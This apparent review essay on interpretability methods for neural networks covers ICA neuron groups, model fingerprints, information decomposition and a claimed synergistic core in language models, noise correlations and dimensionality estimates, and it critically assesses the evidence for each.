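In the reverse test, Liu and colleagues kept only the neurons in ICA groups and masked all other feed-forward outputs. With 128 groups, 830 neurons (9 percent) remained, and GPT-2 classified news with 84.6 percent accuracy. To judge whether sentences were grammatical as well as the intact model did, it needed 2,109 neurons. The team left the attention heads unmasked and did not test the same number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison.

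Neither test checked whether a group has a specific function. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this for 270 groups of SAE features, found by clustering rather than ICA. Suppressing the groups linked to a capability reduced the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated groups did.

### Comparisons with simpler scores and with SAEs

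Pruning removes neurons to reduce the computation a model needs, and it allows ICA groups to be compared directly with a neuron-by-neuron score. *Pruning Large Language Models by Identifying and Preserving Functional Networks* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) standardises each neuron's activity, so that large outputs cannot dominate, and keeps the neurons that ICA assigns to groups. It compares this method mainly with FLAP, which scores each neuron by how much its activity fluctuates. Both methods use the same correction for the removed neurons' average output. The table shows perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The intact models have perplexities of 11.3 and 11.6.

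| Model and share removed | ICA groups | FLAP |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, 20% | 15.8 | 16.3 |
| LLaMA2 7B, 20% | 16.7 | 17.1 |
| Vicuna 7B, 30% | 24.1 | 21.5 |
| LLaMA2 7B, 30% | 25.5 | 23.9 |

ICA has a small advantage at 20 percent but none at 30 percent. Without the correction, it does slightly better in three of the four cases. Knowing which neurons vary together therefore helps little, at least for deciding which ones to remove from a model.

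ICA looks more useful for finding interpretable directions. Liu and Han (2026) showed in *ICA Lens* that FastICA often fails on language models unless the analyst first rescales every activation vector to the same length. With a million activations per layer, the standard procedure gave acceptable results for only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers. Rescaling and a more lenient stopping rule raised the number to 10. One component responded to financial context across the words "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash", whereas SAE features more often peaked on one token or a short span.

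In GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, small sets of ICA components predicted concepts such as news topics about as well as small sets of features from public SAEs. Most components resembled their nearest SAE feature only moderately, so the two methods overlap but are not interchangeable. Used this way, ICA is a feature-level method because each component is a single direction.

### Fingerprints of related models

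Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *FNF*, used ICA groups to detect whether one model derives from another. They ran two models on the same ten texts and extracted 64 groups from each. They averaged the activity of each group's neurons to get one value per token. They computed the rank correlation between every group in one model and every group in the other, averaged each correlation over the ten texts, and took the highest of the 4,096 averages as the score. The table compares this score with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how alike two models' similarity patterns are on a scale from 0 to 1.

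| Models | Relation | CKA | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-chat, Llemma-7B | Shared base, 700 billion tokens of further training | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA2-7B-chat, Vicuna-7B | Shared base, 370 million tokens of further training | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Vicuna-7B, pruned copy | Half the parameters removed | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Mistral-7B, Solar-10.7B | Layers added, then further training | 0.32 | 0.57 |
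| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Same family | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, LLaMA3-8B | Unrelated | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| ChatGLM2-6B, LLaMA3-8B | Unrelated | 0.91 | 0.32 |

Every related pair in the study scored at least 0.46, and every unrelated pair at most 0.38, a separation that CKA did not achieve. The gap is narrow, though, and there were only seven unrelated pairs. The score also doesn't measure how much a model has changed, since Vicuna had much less additional training than Llemma but scored lower.

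Different tokenizers may explain part of the separation. The method compares activity token by token, and models from different families often split text differently. Misaligned tokens would lower their correlations regardless of how their neurons were organised. The team also did not test whether matching single neurons or principal components would work as well. The fingerprint may still be useful for detecting copied models, but its success does not show that the groups have a function.

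### Redundancy, unique information and synergy

Information decomposition starts from mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, the amount by which knowing $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Y$. With two sources and one target, it divides the information into four parts:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red} + \text{Un}_1 + \text{Un}_2 + \text{Syn}$$
$$I(X_1;Y) = \text{Red}+\text{Un}_1, \qquad I(X_2;Y) = \text{Red}+\text{Un}_2$$

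Redundancy is information about a target that either of two sources gives alone, unique information comes from only one source, and synergy is information that requires both together. If the target is on half the time and both sources copy it, there is 1 bit of redundancy. If each source is on half the time, independently of the other, and the target is on when exactly one source is on, there is 1 bit of synergy.

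Three equations cannot determine four unknowns. They do determine one difference:

$$I(X_1;Y)+I(X_2;Y)-I(X_1,X_2;Y) = \text{Red}-\text{Syn}$$

Researchers long used this difference, called co-information, as their only measure. *Redundancy and synergy in dual decompositions of mutual information gain* (2016) notes that they therefore treated redundancy and synergy as mutually exclusive. Separating the two requires an extra assumption, and a common one is that redundancy equals the smaller of the two sources' information:

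$$\text{Red} = \min\{I(X_1;Y),\,I(X_2;Y)\}$$

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, describe this minimum rule as an upper bound on redundancy and acknowledge that it can find redundancy between uncorrelated sources. Co-information fixes the difference between redundancy and synergy, so overestimating redundancy overestimates synergy by the same amount. For example, if the sources are two independent fair coin flips and the target is the pair of results, each flip supplies 1 bit of unique information, but the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy.

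The time-lagged version, integrated information decomposition, divides up the information that two units' current states give about both units' next states. This information can be redundant, unique to either unit or synergistic at the current step, and again at the next step, which gives 16 parts. Persistent synergy is information that is synergistic at both steps, and persistent redundancy is information that is redundant at both. The table, with entries in bits, applies the minimum rule to two independent coins that each keep their value from one step to the next.

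| Present / future | Redundant | Unique to 1 | Unique to 2 | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unique to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Unique to 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Synergistic | 1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

The only real information is the 1 bit that persists in each coin, but the rule gives 2 bits of persistent synergy, with negative entries to balance the total. More generally, for any two independent units, the rule gives zero persistent redundancy, and persistent synergy equal to twice the information that the less predictable unit gives about its own future. Two units can therefore score as highly synergistic just because each changes smoothly and independently of the other.

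### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (January 2026) applied the time-lagged method to Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek V2 Lite in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*. They followed work by Andrea Luppi and colleagues, who found that synergy in the human brain is concentrated in regions associated with complex thought, and redundancy in sensory and motor regions.

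Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues gave the models 60 prompts, ranging from grammar correction to story writing, and had them generate 100 tokens for each. At every token, they recorded the length of each attention head's output vector. In DeepSeek, a mixture-of-experts model, they used experts instead of heads. They computed persistent synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads, and averaged each head's values over all its partners. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted each head's redundancy rank from its synergy rank.

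The result was highest in the middle layers and lowest near the input and output. In Pythia 1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it. Networks built from the pairwise synergies had shorter paths between heads than networks built from the redundancies, which divided more clearly into clusters. Luppi and colleagues had found the same differences in the brain.

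A head can rank high even if it has more redundancy than synergy. It could have ten times as much redundancy as synergy and still rank as the most synergistic in its model, if the other heads had even more.

Accounts also differ on which redundancy measure the study used. Its methods section describes taking the minimum separately for each value of the target, but Riedl and Rosas report that it used the plain minimum rule. Rosas worked on both papers. Both rules give the same table for the two coins, so the middle-layer peak could mean that heads there vary smoothly and independently. A simple check would be to pair one head's output during one prompt with another head's output during a different prompt, since any synergy that remained could not come from the heads working together.

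Noise can also change the balance. In an example from *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems* (Liardi, Rosas and colleagues, 2024), the noise grows a hundredfold while the relationship between two sources and a target stays the same. Under the minimum rule, synergy falls from 56 to 26 percent of the total information. Liardi and colleagues recommend comparing each system with random systems that have the same total information. The synergistic-core study does not report this comparison, so differences between layers in how predictable the heads are could contribute to the pattern.

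Recording only the length of a head's output discards its direction. If a head wrote two opposite vectors of equal length for "true" and "false", its recorded activity would be the same for both. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that length is a simplification. Analyzing heads in pairs also misses rules that involve three or more heads, as pairwise correlations did in the three-unit example.

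### Ablation without a layer-matched control

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues removed heads or experts one after another, starting with the most synergistic, and measured how much the model's predictions changed from the original. In all four models, removing units in this order changed the predictions more than removing them in random order. They also added random noise to the weights of the most synergistic 25 percent of units and tested the models on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. Accuracy fell more than when they added noise to random units, and it fell least when they added noise to the most redundant units.

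As in Xu's tests on natural text, the random units came from the whole model, and the study reports no control matched by layer. Removing a quarter of the heads by synergy rank can remove most of the heads in a few middle layers, while removing the same number at random leaves about three quarters of the heads in each layer. The results may therefore show only that concentrated damage to the middle layers is harmful.

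Evidence on how much middle layers matter is mixed. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies in which models lost little performance when researchers removed whole middle layers, and others that found these layers important for generalising to unfamiliar data. They reconcile these findings by arguing that simple benchmarks do not require the integration that middle layers perform. Ranking heads only by their distance from the middle layer would be a simple baseline for comparison with synergy. A stronger test would compare the most and least synergistic heads within the same layer.

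### Training only the synergistic heads

In the fine-tuning experiment, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues updated only the most synergistic half of the heads in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, only the most redundant half, or a random half, with five runs for each. One version used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts, and the other used supervised training on worked solutions.

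Under reinforcement learning, training the synergistic half of the heads gave the highest MATH accuracy. Hedges' $g$ was about 1.4 against random heads and 5.0 against redundant heads. This measure is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation across runs, with a correction for small samples. With five runs per group, a rough 95 percent interval for the comparison with random heads is 0 to 2.8, so the advantage over them could be very small. An effect of 5.0 is much harder to attribute to chance, but the gain in accuracy could still be small, because $g$ can be high when repeated runs give nearly identical scores.

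For each run, the team reported the highest score among several checkpoints on the same benchmark, which tends to inflate every group's score. The layer problem also remains, since the experiment largely compares training the middle of the model with training its two ends.

With supervised training, there was no significant difference between the groups. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that supervised training encourages memorisation, which any part of the model can support, while reinforcement learning encourages generalisation. But reinforcement learning used the MATH training set and supervised training used OpenMathInstruct-2, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the training method from that of the data.

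### Information decomposition as a test of emergence

In October 2026, Riedl and Rosas argued that AI researchers use "synergy" and "emergence" so loosely that nobody can compare or properly dispute their claims. They proposed calling a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about a task-relevant outcome. They considered simpler measures still useful, but said these often fail to distinguish synergy from redundancy.

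One of their tests does not need a redundancy measure. It takes a summary $V$ of the whole system and compares how well $V$ predicts its own future with how well the individual parts $X_k$ predict it:

$$\Psi = I(V_t;V_{t+1}) - \sum_k I(X_{k,t};V_{t+1})$$

When the two coins keep their values and $V$ is the pair of results, $\Psi = 2-1-1 = 0$, which correctly indicates no emergence. If the coins instead change at random but always match or always differ, and $V$ records which, then $\Psi = 1-0-0 = 1$. A negative $\Psi$ is inconclusive because the sum counts redundant information more than once.

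Riedl and Rosas also test whether pairs of units have positive synergy about the pair's joint future. Under the minimum rule, this test gives 1 bit for the two unrelated coins, so a positive score alone cannot establish emergence. They acknowledge that the theory does not determine which parts, target, timescale or redundancy measure to use, and they call for robustness tests.

They present the synergistic core as a worked example and call it causally necessary for capabilities that require integration. But the study does not meet their criterion, because it measured synergy about the heads' future output lengths, not about task success. A direct test would measure how much information two heads jointly carry about whether the model's answer is correct. If synergy identifies heads that work together, removing a high-synergy pair should harm performance more than removing each head separately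 does in total, and this excess should be larger than for other pairs from the same layers.

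## Noise correlations and what counts as noise in an artificial network

Two units have a noise correlation if their responses vary together across repeats of the same stimulus. Neuroscientists study these correlations because they affect how accurately a readout can recover the stimulus from a population. A trained network usually gives identical activations for the same input, so researchers must decide what to vary before they can measure its noise correlations. In most studies so far, researchers added random noise to image or speech networks. The noise made some of these networks more robust, but few of the studies tested whether correlations in the noise mattered. A limited search found no study of noise correlations in a language model.

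### Signal and noise correlations

*Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (Panzeri, Janotte et al., 2022) gives the standard definitions. Signal correlation measures how similarly two units' average responses change across stimuli, so it is positive for two cells that both prefer vertical edges. Noise correlation measures how similarly two units' responses vary across repeats of the same stimulus. It is positive if one cell tends to respond more strongly than usual to a vertical edge when the other does.

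If a researcher pools all stimuli and trials, the covariance of two units is the sum of a signal part and a noise part:

$$\text{Cov}(x_i,x_j) = \text{Cov}_s\big(f_i(s),f_j(s)\big) + \text{E}_s\big[\text{Cov}(x_i,x_j\mid s)\big]$$

Here $f_i(s)$ is unit $i$'s average response to stimulus $s$. Schneidman and colleagues pooled every moment of a film, so their retinal couplings mixed both terms. In a deterministic network, the second term is zero if each input is treated as a separate stimulus.

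### Why noise correlations can help or harm

Suppose a readout has to tell two stimuli apart by taking a weighted sum of the units. Let $\delta$ be the vector of differences between the units' two average responses, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of their noise, which is the same for both stimuli. With the best weights, the distance between the two averages of the sum, measured in standard deviations, is $d'$, where

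$$d'^2 = \delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

The table gives $d'^2$ for two units whose noise has a variance of 1.

| Noise correlation | Both averages rise by 1 | One rises by 1, the other falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 4 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 4 |

When both averages rise, the best readout adds the units, and their shared noise adds up. A correlation of 0.5 raises the variance of the sum from 2 to 3. When one average rises and the other falls, the best readout subtracts the units, which cancels shared noise and lowers the variance to 1. The signal is 2 in both cases, so $d'^2$ is 4/3 for the sum and 4 for the difference.

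Neuroscientists call this the sign rule: noise correlations reduce information when they have the same sign as signal correlations. *Strong, but not weak, noise correlations are beneficial for population coding* (Mahuas, Buffet and colleagues, 2024) derives an exception for strong noise correlations and reports it in the rat retina. Suppose the second unit's average rises by only 0.5. Then $d'^2$ is 1.25 with independent noise, 1.00 with a correlation of 0.5, and 1.84 with a correlation of 0.9. At 0.9, the readout can use the weaker unit mainly to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the stronger one. In the retina, positive noise correlations generally reduced information about a flickering checkerboard, as the sign rule predicts, but increased information about moving disks, even though the signal correlations were also positive.

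In a large population, even weak correlations can do a lot of damage. If $N$ units all rise by 1 and every pair has a noise correlation of $c$,

$$d'^2 = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)c}$$

*The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) describes a correlation of 0.1 as typical of retinal and cortical neurons. At that correlation, 100 units give 9.2 and 1,000 units give 9.9. The result cannot exceed 10 for any number of units, whereas 1,000 independent units would give 1,000.

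Neuroscientists measure the effect of noise correlations by comparing how well a decoder recovers the stimulus before and after the correlations are removed. They remove them by shuffling each neuron's responses separately across repeats of one stimulus, like the earlier shuffle within code and within prose. According to Panzeri and colleagues, shuffling usually increases the information in cortical recordings, so the correlations were limiting it.

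### Information-limiting correlations

Linear Fisher information extends $d'^2$ to a stimulus that varies continuously, such as the angle of an edge. It replaces the difference between two averages with $f'$, the rate at which each unit's average response changes with the stimulus:

$$I = f'^\top\Sigma^{-1}f'$$

For a small change $\Delta s$ in the stimulus, $d'^2 = I(\Delta s)^2$. The best unbiased linear estimate of the stimulus has variance $1/I$, so doubling the information halves the variance.

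Not all positive correlations put a ceiling on information. Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2014), in *Information-limiting correlations*, concluded that only one pattern does, in which the covariance of each pair is proportional to the product of the two units' rates of change. They called these differential correlations. Adding them to a covariance $\Sigma_0$ that alone would allow information $I_0$ gives

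$$\Sigma = \Sigma_0 + \varepsilon f'f'^\top, \qquad I = \frac{I_0}{1+\varepsilon I_0}$$

$I$ stays below $1/\varepsilon$ however large $I_0$ becomes, because the extra noise moves the population exactly as a real change in the stimulus would, and no readout can distinguish the two. The earlier example has $\varepsilon=0.1$, which gives its limit of 10.

Noise in the stimulus produces this pattern. *Modelling the neural code in large populations of correlated neurons* includes a simulation of 200 neurons that respond independently to an edge whose angle is noisy. Information about the noisy angle grows in proportion to the number of neurons, but the input noise caps information about the true angle.

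Differential correlations can be too small to see in individual pairs. Suppose 10,000 neurons have independent noise with a variance of 1, and each changes its average response by 0.1 per degree. Their total information is 100. Adding differential correlations with $\varepsilon=0.01$ creates a correlation of only about 0.0001 between each pair but halves the information. Moreno-Bote and colleagues therefore recommended looking for their effect on a decoder instead of measuring the correlations directly.

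Researchers still disagree about whether such correlations limit the brain in practice. Kafashan, Jaffe and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations*, reported signs of them. Moosavi, Hindupur and Shimazaki (2026), in *Population coding under the scale invariance of high-dimensional noise*, reached the opposite conclusion from recordings of about 17,600 to 21,500 neurons in the visual cortex of each of five mice. The largest noise components lay too far from the direction of $f'$ to impose a limit. Extrapolating from fitted curves, Moosavi and colleagues estimated that each doubling of the number of neurons in one mouse would increase the information by about 43 percent, but they acknowledge that the retina must ultimately limit what the cortex can receive.

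### What to vary in a network that repeats itself

If the same input always gives the same activations, $\Sigma$ is zero and $d'$ is infinite for any two inputs that the network represents differently, so the formulas are of no use until something varies.

In neuroscience, Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke call a response noisy if it varies between trials with an identical stimulus, even if the cause is deterministic, such as other activity in the brain. Noise in this sense is whatever the experimenter does not hold fixed. The same definition works for an artificial network, but the meaning of a noise correlation then depends on what the researcher varies.

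The simplest way to introduce noise into an artificial network is to add small random values to its input. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of unit $i$, which lists how much its activation changes with each input value. If every input value gets independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the covariance of units $i$ and $j$ is approximately $\sigma^2\,g_i\cdot g_j$, and their correlation is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. The correlation therefore describes how similarly the two units respond to small changes in the input, and a researcher can calculate it from the gradients without running noisy trials. *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices* describes a related effect in brains, where noise in the input travels the same pathway as the signal and so creates noise correlations.

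A researcher can also add noise to a hidden layer and choose how it is correlated across units. The noise correlations in later layers then depend on the network's weights. Units in those layers that share inputs become correlated even if the added noise is independent.

**Dropout.** This training method sets randomly chosen units to zero, and a researcher can leave it on after training. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2025), in *Category learning in deep neural networks*, treat it as a form of neural noise. If units $i$ and $j$ take weighted sums of the activations $a_k$, and dropout removes each input with probability $p$ and rescales the rest to preserve the average, then

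$$\text{Cov}(x_i,x_j) = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_k w_{ik}w_{jk}a_k^2$$

When dropout is the source of noise, the correlation between two units reflects how much their active inputs overlap. For example, two units that each add up two equally active inputs, one of which they share, have a correlation of 0.5. Turning on dropout in a network trained without it also creates activity unlike anything the network encountered in training.

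A language model can continue the same prompt many times with different random choices. The runs have the same activations until their sampled tokens differ, and after that their activations differ because they are processing different text. A correlation across runs therefore counts as noise if the prompt is treated as the stimulus, but as signal if the full text is.

**Paraphrases and shared labels.** A trial can be one of many texts that share a meaning or a label, in which case noise includes the effects of everything else about the text. In the earlier example, two units had a correlation of 0.64 because both responded more to computer code than to prose. This was a signal correlation because the conditions were code and prose. If the conditions were topics instead, and half of the texts on each topic were code, the same 0.64 would be a noise correlation caused by a real property of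 the text that the researcher had not labelled.

Retraining a network from different random weights gives variation that resembles differences between animals more than differences between trials. Units must also first be matched between copies, because unit 5 in one copy has no particular relation to unit 5 in another. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compares neurons between copies by correlating their activations over 100 million tokens. Those correlations pool all tokens and mostly reflect shared responses to the text. A noise correlation would instead measure whether two units, each matched across copies, deviate from their usual responses in the same copies, and estimating it would take many copies.

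### Adding correlated noise to an image network

In *Convolutional Neural Networks Regularized by Correlated Noise*, Dutta, Tripp and Taylor (2018) trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten categories, and added correlated noise to its first layer. As in the visual cortex, the noise was more strongly correlated between units that were close together or had similar weights. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly, including in a test where a checkerboard hid part of each image.

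| Noise in first layer | Clean, no dropout | Clean, dropout | Checkerboard, no dropout | Checkerboard, dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.5 | 84.2 | 46.8 | 63.1 |
| Independent Gaussian, fixed size | 72.6 | 85.1 | 45.5 | 67.3 |
| Correlated Gaussian | 80.8 | 84.2 | 58.1 | 58.4 |
| Independent Poisson | 71.8 | 84.4 | 44.6 | 63.8 |
| Correlated Poisson | 76.8 | 84.9 | 47.5 | 68.1 |

Correlated Gaussian noise raised accuracy on clean images by 5.3 points without dropout but gave no gain with dropout. Dutta and colleagues emphasise the results on partly hidden images, where a network with correlated noise did best in all six tests without dropout and in four of the six with dropout.

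The two Poisson versions allow the fairest test of correlation, because each unit has nearly the same distribution of noise in both. Without dropout, the correlated version did better on clean images and on all six kinds of hidden image. With dropout, it did better on four of the six, and its advantage on clean images was only 0.5 points. Correlations in the noise can therefore matter, but dropout provides much of the same benefit without requiring a large matrix. The correlated noise needed one with about 105 million entries for this layer alone, even after the team had cut the layer from 96 filters to 10.

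This kind of noise can help even though positive correlations between similar units tend to limit information. The Gaussian networks ran without noise at test time, so the noise had its effect during training. Shared noise may have made later layers depend less on signals that it easily disrupted, but the study did not examine those layers to check.

### Noise and adversarial attacks

Later work examined how noise affected the internal responses of larger networks. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (Dapello, Feather and colleagues, 2021) studied adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes to an input chosen to make a network misclassify it. The image network began with a simulated visual cortex whose noise matched recordings from primates, and the speech network added Gaussian noise to the output of a simulated inner ear.

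In both networks, noise spread the responses to a clean input into a cloud. The team trained a linear classifier to separate this cloud from the responses to attacked versions of the same input. The classifier could hardly do so for small attacks, so their effect was hidden within the normal variation. An attack shifts the average response, and more noise lowers $d'$ by making that shift smaller relative to the variation.

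More noise also makes different categories harder to separate. In a smaller image network, accuracy on clean images fell as the noise increased. In the speech network, accuracy under attack peaked at an intermediate noise level.

Noise can give a false impression of robustness by making it harder for an attacker to calculate a good attack. To avoid this, the team averaged the attacker's calculations over several noise samples. They also trained the speech network with noise and then turned it off for testing. The network was still more robust than one trained without noise, so training with noise had itself improved robustness. Leaving the noise on during testing improved it further.

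These experiments manipulated the amount of noise, not its correlations. The missing test is to shuffle the noise in a later layer across trials, separately for each unit, and feed the result to the rest of the network. A change in accuracy would show that the correlations mattered.

### Comparing noisy networks

Most scores that compare two networks use only their average responses. Duong, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Representational dissimilarity metric spaces for stochastic neural networks*, developed a distance that also compares their noise. For one input, the squared distance between networks A and B is

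$$\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2 + \min_U\big\|\Sigma_A^{1/2}-\Sigma_B^{1/2}U\big\|^2$$

The first term compares the average responses, and the second compares the size and orientation of the noise. $U$ is a rotation or reflection. The method averages this comparison over inputs after rotating one network's activity to match the other's as closely as possible.

An example with two units, each with a noise variance of 1, shows why both terms are needed. If the correlation between the units' noise is 0.5 in A and −0.5 in B, the second term is 0.54. Rotating B's activity by 90 degrees reduces this term to zero, so noise alone cannot distinguish the networks. But if the average responses in both networks lie along the same line, the rotation makes them perpendicular. In a test with 99 artificial networks that differed only in their noise, the full distance recovered how the networks were related, while standard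 similarity scores could not distinguish them.

Duong and colleagues then compared 1,800 variational autoencoders, which represent each image as a probability distribution instead of a single point. Distances that included noise often identified a network's training method more accurately than distances between averages. Because standard variational autoencoders give each unit independent noise, this result shows that the amount of noise is informative but doesn't show whether noise correlations are.

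The team also compared 339 image classifiers by adding noise to their inputs. The arrangement of networks based on the noise term differed from the one based on average responses, and at some noise levels it reflected both the size and the strength of the noisy patches used in training. By the gradient formula, noise added to the input measures sensitivity to small changes, so training with noisy images should affect that sensitivity. The team did not manipulate the noise inside the networks.

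### Following Fisher information through the layers

In *Fisher Information Flow in Artificial Neural Networks*, Weimar, Rachbauer and colleagues (2025) used noise from a real measurement. They photographed a small figure at different horizontal positions, in light so dim that camera noise dominated the image. Repeated photographs at one position served as trials. They trained a network to estimate the position and measured the Fisher information in each layer.

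Before training, the network lost much of the information between input and output. After training, about 80 percent of the information in the photographs reached the output, as did nearly all of the information in a simulated dataset with Gaussian noise. The remaining loss in the photographs seems to come from having to cover a wide range of positions, because it vanished when the team trained a network on only the three central positions instead of all 13.

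Linear Fisher information misses anything encoded only in the variance of the responses. The team therefore passed each layer's activity through many random nonlinear units, which can turn such information into differences in average response, and added units until the estimate levelled off. This made little difference to the estimate in most layers.

The measure also helped predict when to stop training. No unbiased estimate can have an average squared error below $1/I$, so a training error below that level suggests that the network has begun to memorise its examples. Stopping training at that level came close to the point where error on new data was lowest. This supports total information as a useful statistic, but without a shuffling test it does not show how much the correlations contributed.

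Weimar and colleagues left it to future work to study networks with skip connections, which let a layer's input bypass the layer. Transformers have such connections, and their attention heads also move information between positions in the text. The vector at one position can therefore gain information from one layer to the next, but the vectors at all positions together cannot, because each layer computes them entirely from the previous layer's vectors.

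Training can shape both a network's sensitivity and its noise. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal showed, in theory and in tests on handwritten digits, that learning categories concentrates Fisher information near the boundaries between them, which makes a network most sensitive where a small change could alter the answer. In *Toward stochastic neural computing* (2023), Qi, Zhu and colleagues built networks that pass both average responses and noise covariances from layer to layer, so training can adjust the covariances directly, without simulating repeated trials.

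### An experiment for language models

The closest language-model study the search found was *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026), which measures correlations between a layer's activations at one position in a text and those at earlier positions. These correlations are stronger in deeper layers. Removing features that persist through the text reduces them significantly, but removing a variable that does not persist has no such effect. The study concerns the content that nearby positions share, not variation across repeats.

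To measure noise correlations, a researcher could use different stories as trials. Each story would mention a number from 46 to 55 and end by asking whether it is above 50. The right answer depends only on the number, so any effect of the rest of the story is noise for this task.

1. Write 5,000 stories and run each one with all ten numbers.
2. Record 200 units at the last token before the answer.
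3. For each number, calculate the units' average responses and their covariance across stories.
4. Fit a decoder for neighbouring numbers on half of the stories and test it on the rest. Repeat this after shuffling each unit's values across stories, separately for each number.

If shuffling improved the decoder, the noise correlations were limiting it. The decoder is a linear probe, so the experiment would also show how far variation between stories limits probes. Repeating it with 10, 50 and 100 units would show whether information levels off as units are added.

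The large number of stories matters because, as Nejatbakhsh, Garon and Williams (2023) explain in *Estimating Noise Correlations Across Continuous Conditions With Wishart Processes*, a covariance estimated from fewer trials than units wrongly contains directions with no noise. For animal experiments, they solve this by pooling data from similar stimuli. With a language model, it is easier to run more trials.

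One likely confound is the length of the activation vector. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that in one layer of Pythia-1.4B, a vector's position along the direction of greatest variance had a correlation above 0.999 with its length. If some stories produce longer vectors than others, most units could appear to share noise for that reason alone. The researcher should therefore repeat the analysis after rescaling every vector to the same length, and also run it on a network with random weights.

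Using every story with every number also allows an intervention. A researcher could estimate a story's contribution by averaging its activations over nine of the numbers and subtracting the average for all stories. When the model processes the same story with the tenth number, the researcher could remove only the part of this contribution that lies along $f'$, the direction in which activity changes with the number. If information-limiting noise affects the model's behaviour, this should make the model's preference for "yes" over "no" vary less from story to story. Removing an equally large part at right angles to $f'$ should have a smaller effect.

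## The dimensionality peak in the middle layers of language models

The dimensionality of a set of activations is the number of independent ways in which they vary. In several families of trained language models, estimates of this number rise in the early or middle layers and then fall. Around this peak, probes for grammar and meaning first approach their best accuracy, and activations best predict human brain responses. The peak appears only with training. Its height depends on which inputs a researcher compares and how many. This height cannot be a dimension in the strict mathematical sense. A limited search found no study that changed the dimensionality at the peak and measured the effect on the model's behaviour.

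### Counting linear dimensions

Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in the activations and the variance along each one. These variances are the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the covariance matrix. The participation ratio turns them into a count:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is $D$. Eigenvalues of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give $8^2/20 = 3.2$, which is less than five because one direction has half of the variance. One eigenvalue of 100 and a hundred eigenvalues of 1 give $200^2/10{,}100 = 3.96$. Without the large eigenvalue the ratio would be 100, so one direction with very high variance can make the ratio small even when the activations vary along many others.

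Effective rank is less sensitive to this problem. It is defined as $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue's share of the total variance. In the second example it is 20.

Outsized directions are common in language models. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) computed the entropy $-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$ for the vectors of all the tokens in a single text, without subtracting their average. The entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, at the point where the start-of-text token's vector became thousands of times longer. When they removed the first layer's feed-forward contribution to that token in Llama 3 8B, the normalised entropy stayed at 0.4–0.5 instead of falling to 0.02, which showed that this one token had caused the apparent compression of the whole text.

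### Estimating intrinsic dimension from neighbours

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the possibly curved surface where the activations lie. For points spread evenly around a circle, the two coordinates have equal variance and are uncorrelated, so the participation ratio is 2, but the intrinsic dimension is 1 because the angle alone locates a point. If a network instead represents the angle $\theta$ by the sines and cosines of $\theta$, $2\theta$ and so on up to $10\theta$, the participation ratio rises to 20 while the intrinsic dimension is still 1. Neuroscientists make the same distinction, and *Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity* (2021) argues that comparing the two could reveal principles of neural computation.

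The usual estimators rely on distances between neighbouring points. Suppose a point's second-nearest neighbour is at distance $r_2$. If the points are evenly spread nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere within that distance. In $d$ dimensions, a ball whose radius is smaller by a factor of $\mu$ has $\mu^{-d}$ of the volume, so

$$P\!\left(\frac{r_2}{r_1} > \mu\right) = \mu^{-d}$$

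The TwoNN estimator uses this to find $d$. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) sets out the steps:

1. For each activation vector, measure the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ to its two nearest neighbours and compute $\mu = r_2/r_1$.
2. Sort the ratios, and for each one find $F$, the share of ratios that are no larger.
3. Plot $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln\mu$.
4. Fit a straight line through the origin. Its slope is the estimate of $d$.

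On a densely sampled circle, the median ratio is 2, which gives a slope of 1. The median falls to 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.017 in 40. In high-dimensional data, a point's nearest neighbours are almost equally far from it, so small errors in distance have a large effect on the estimate.

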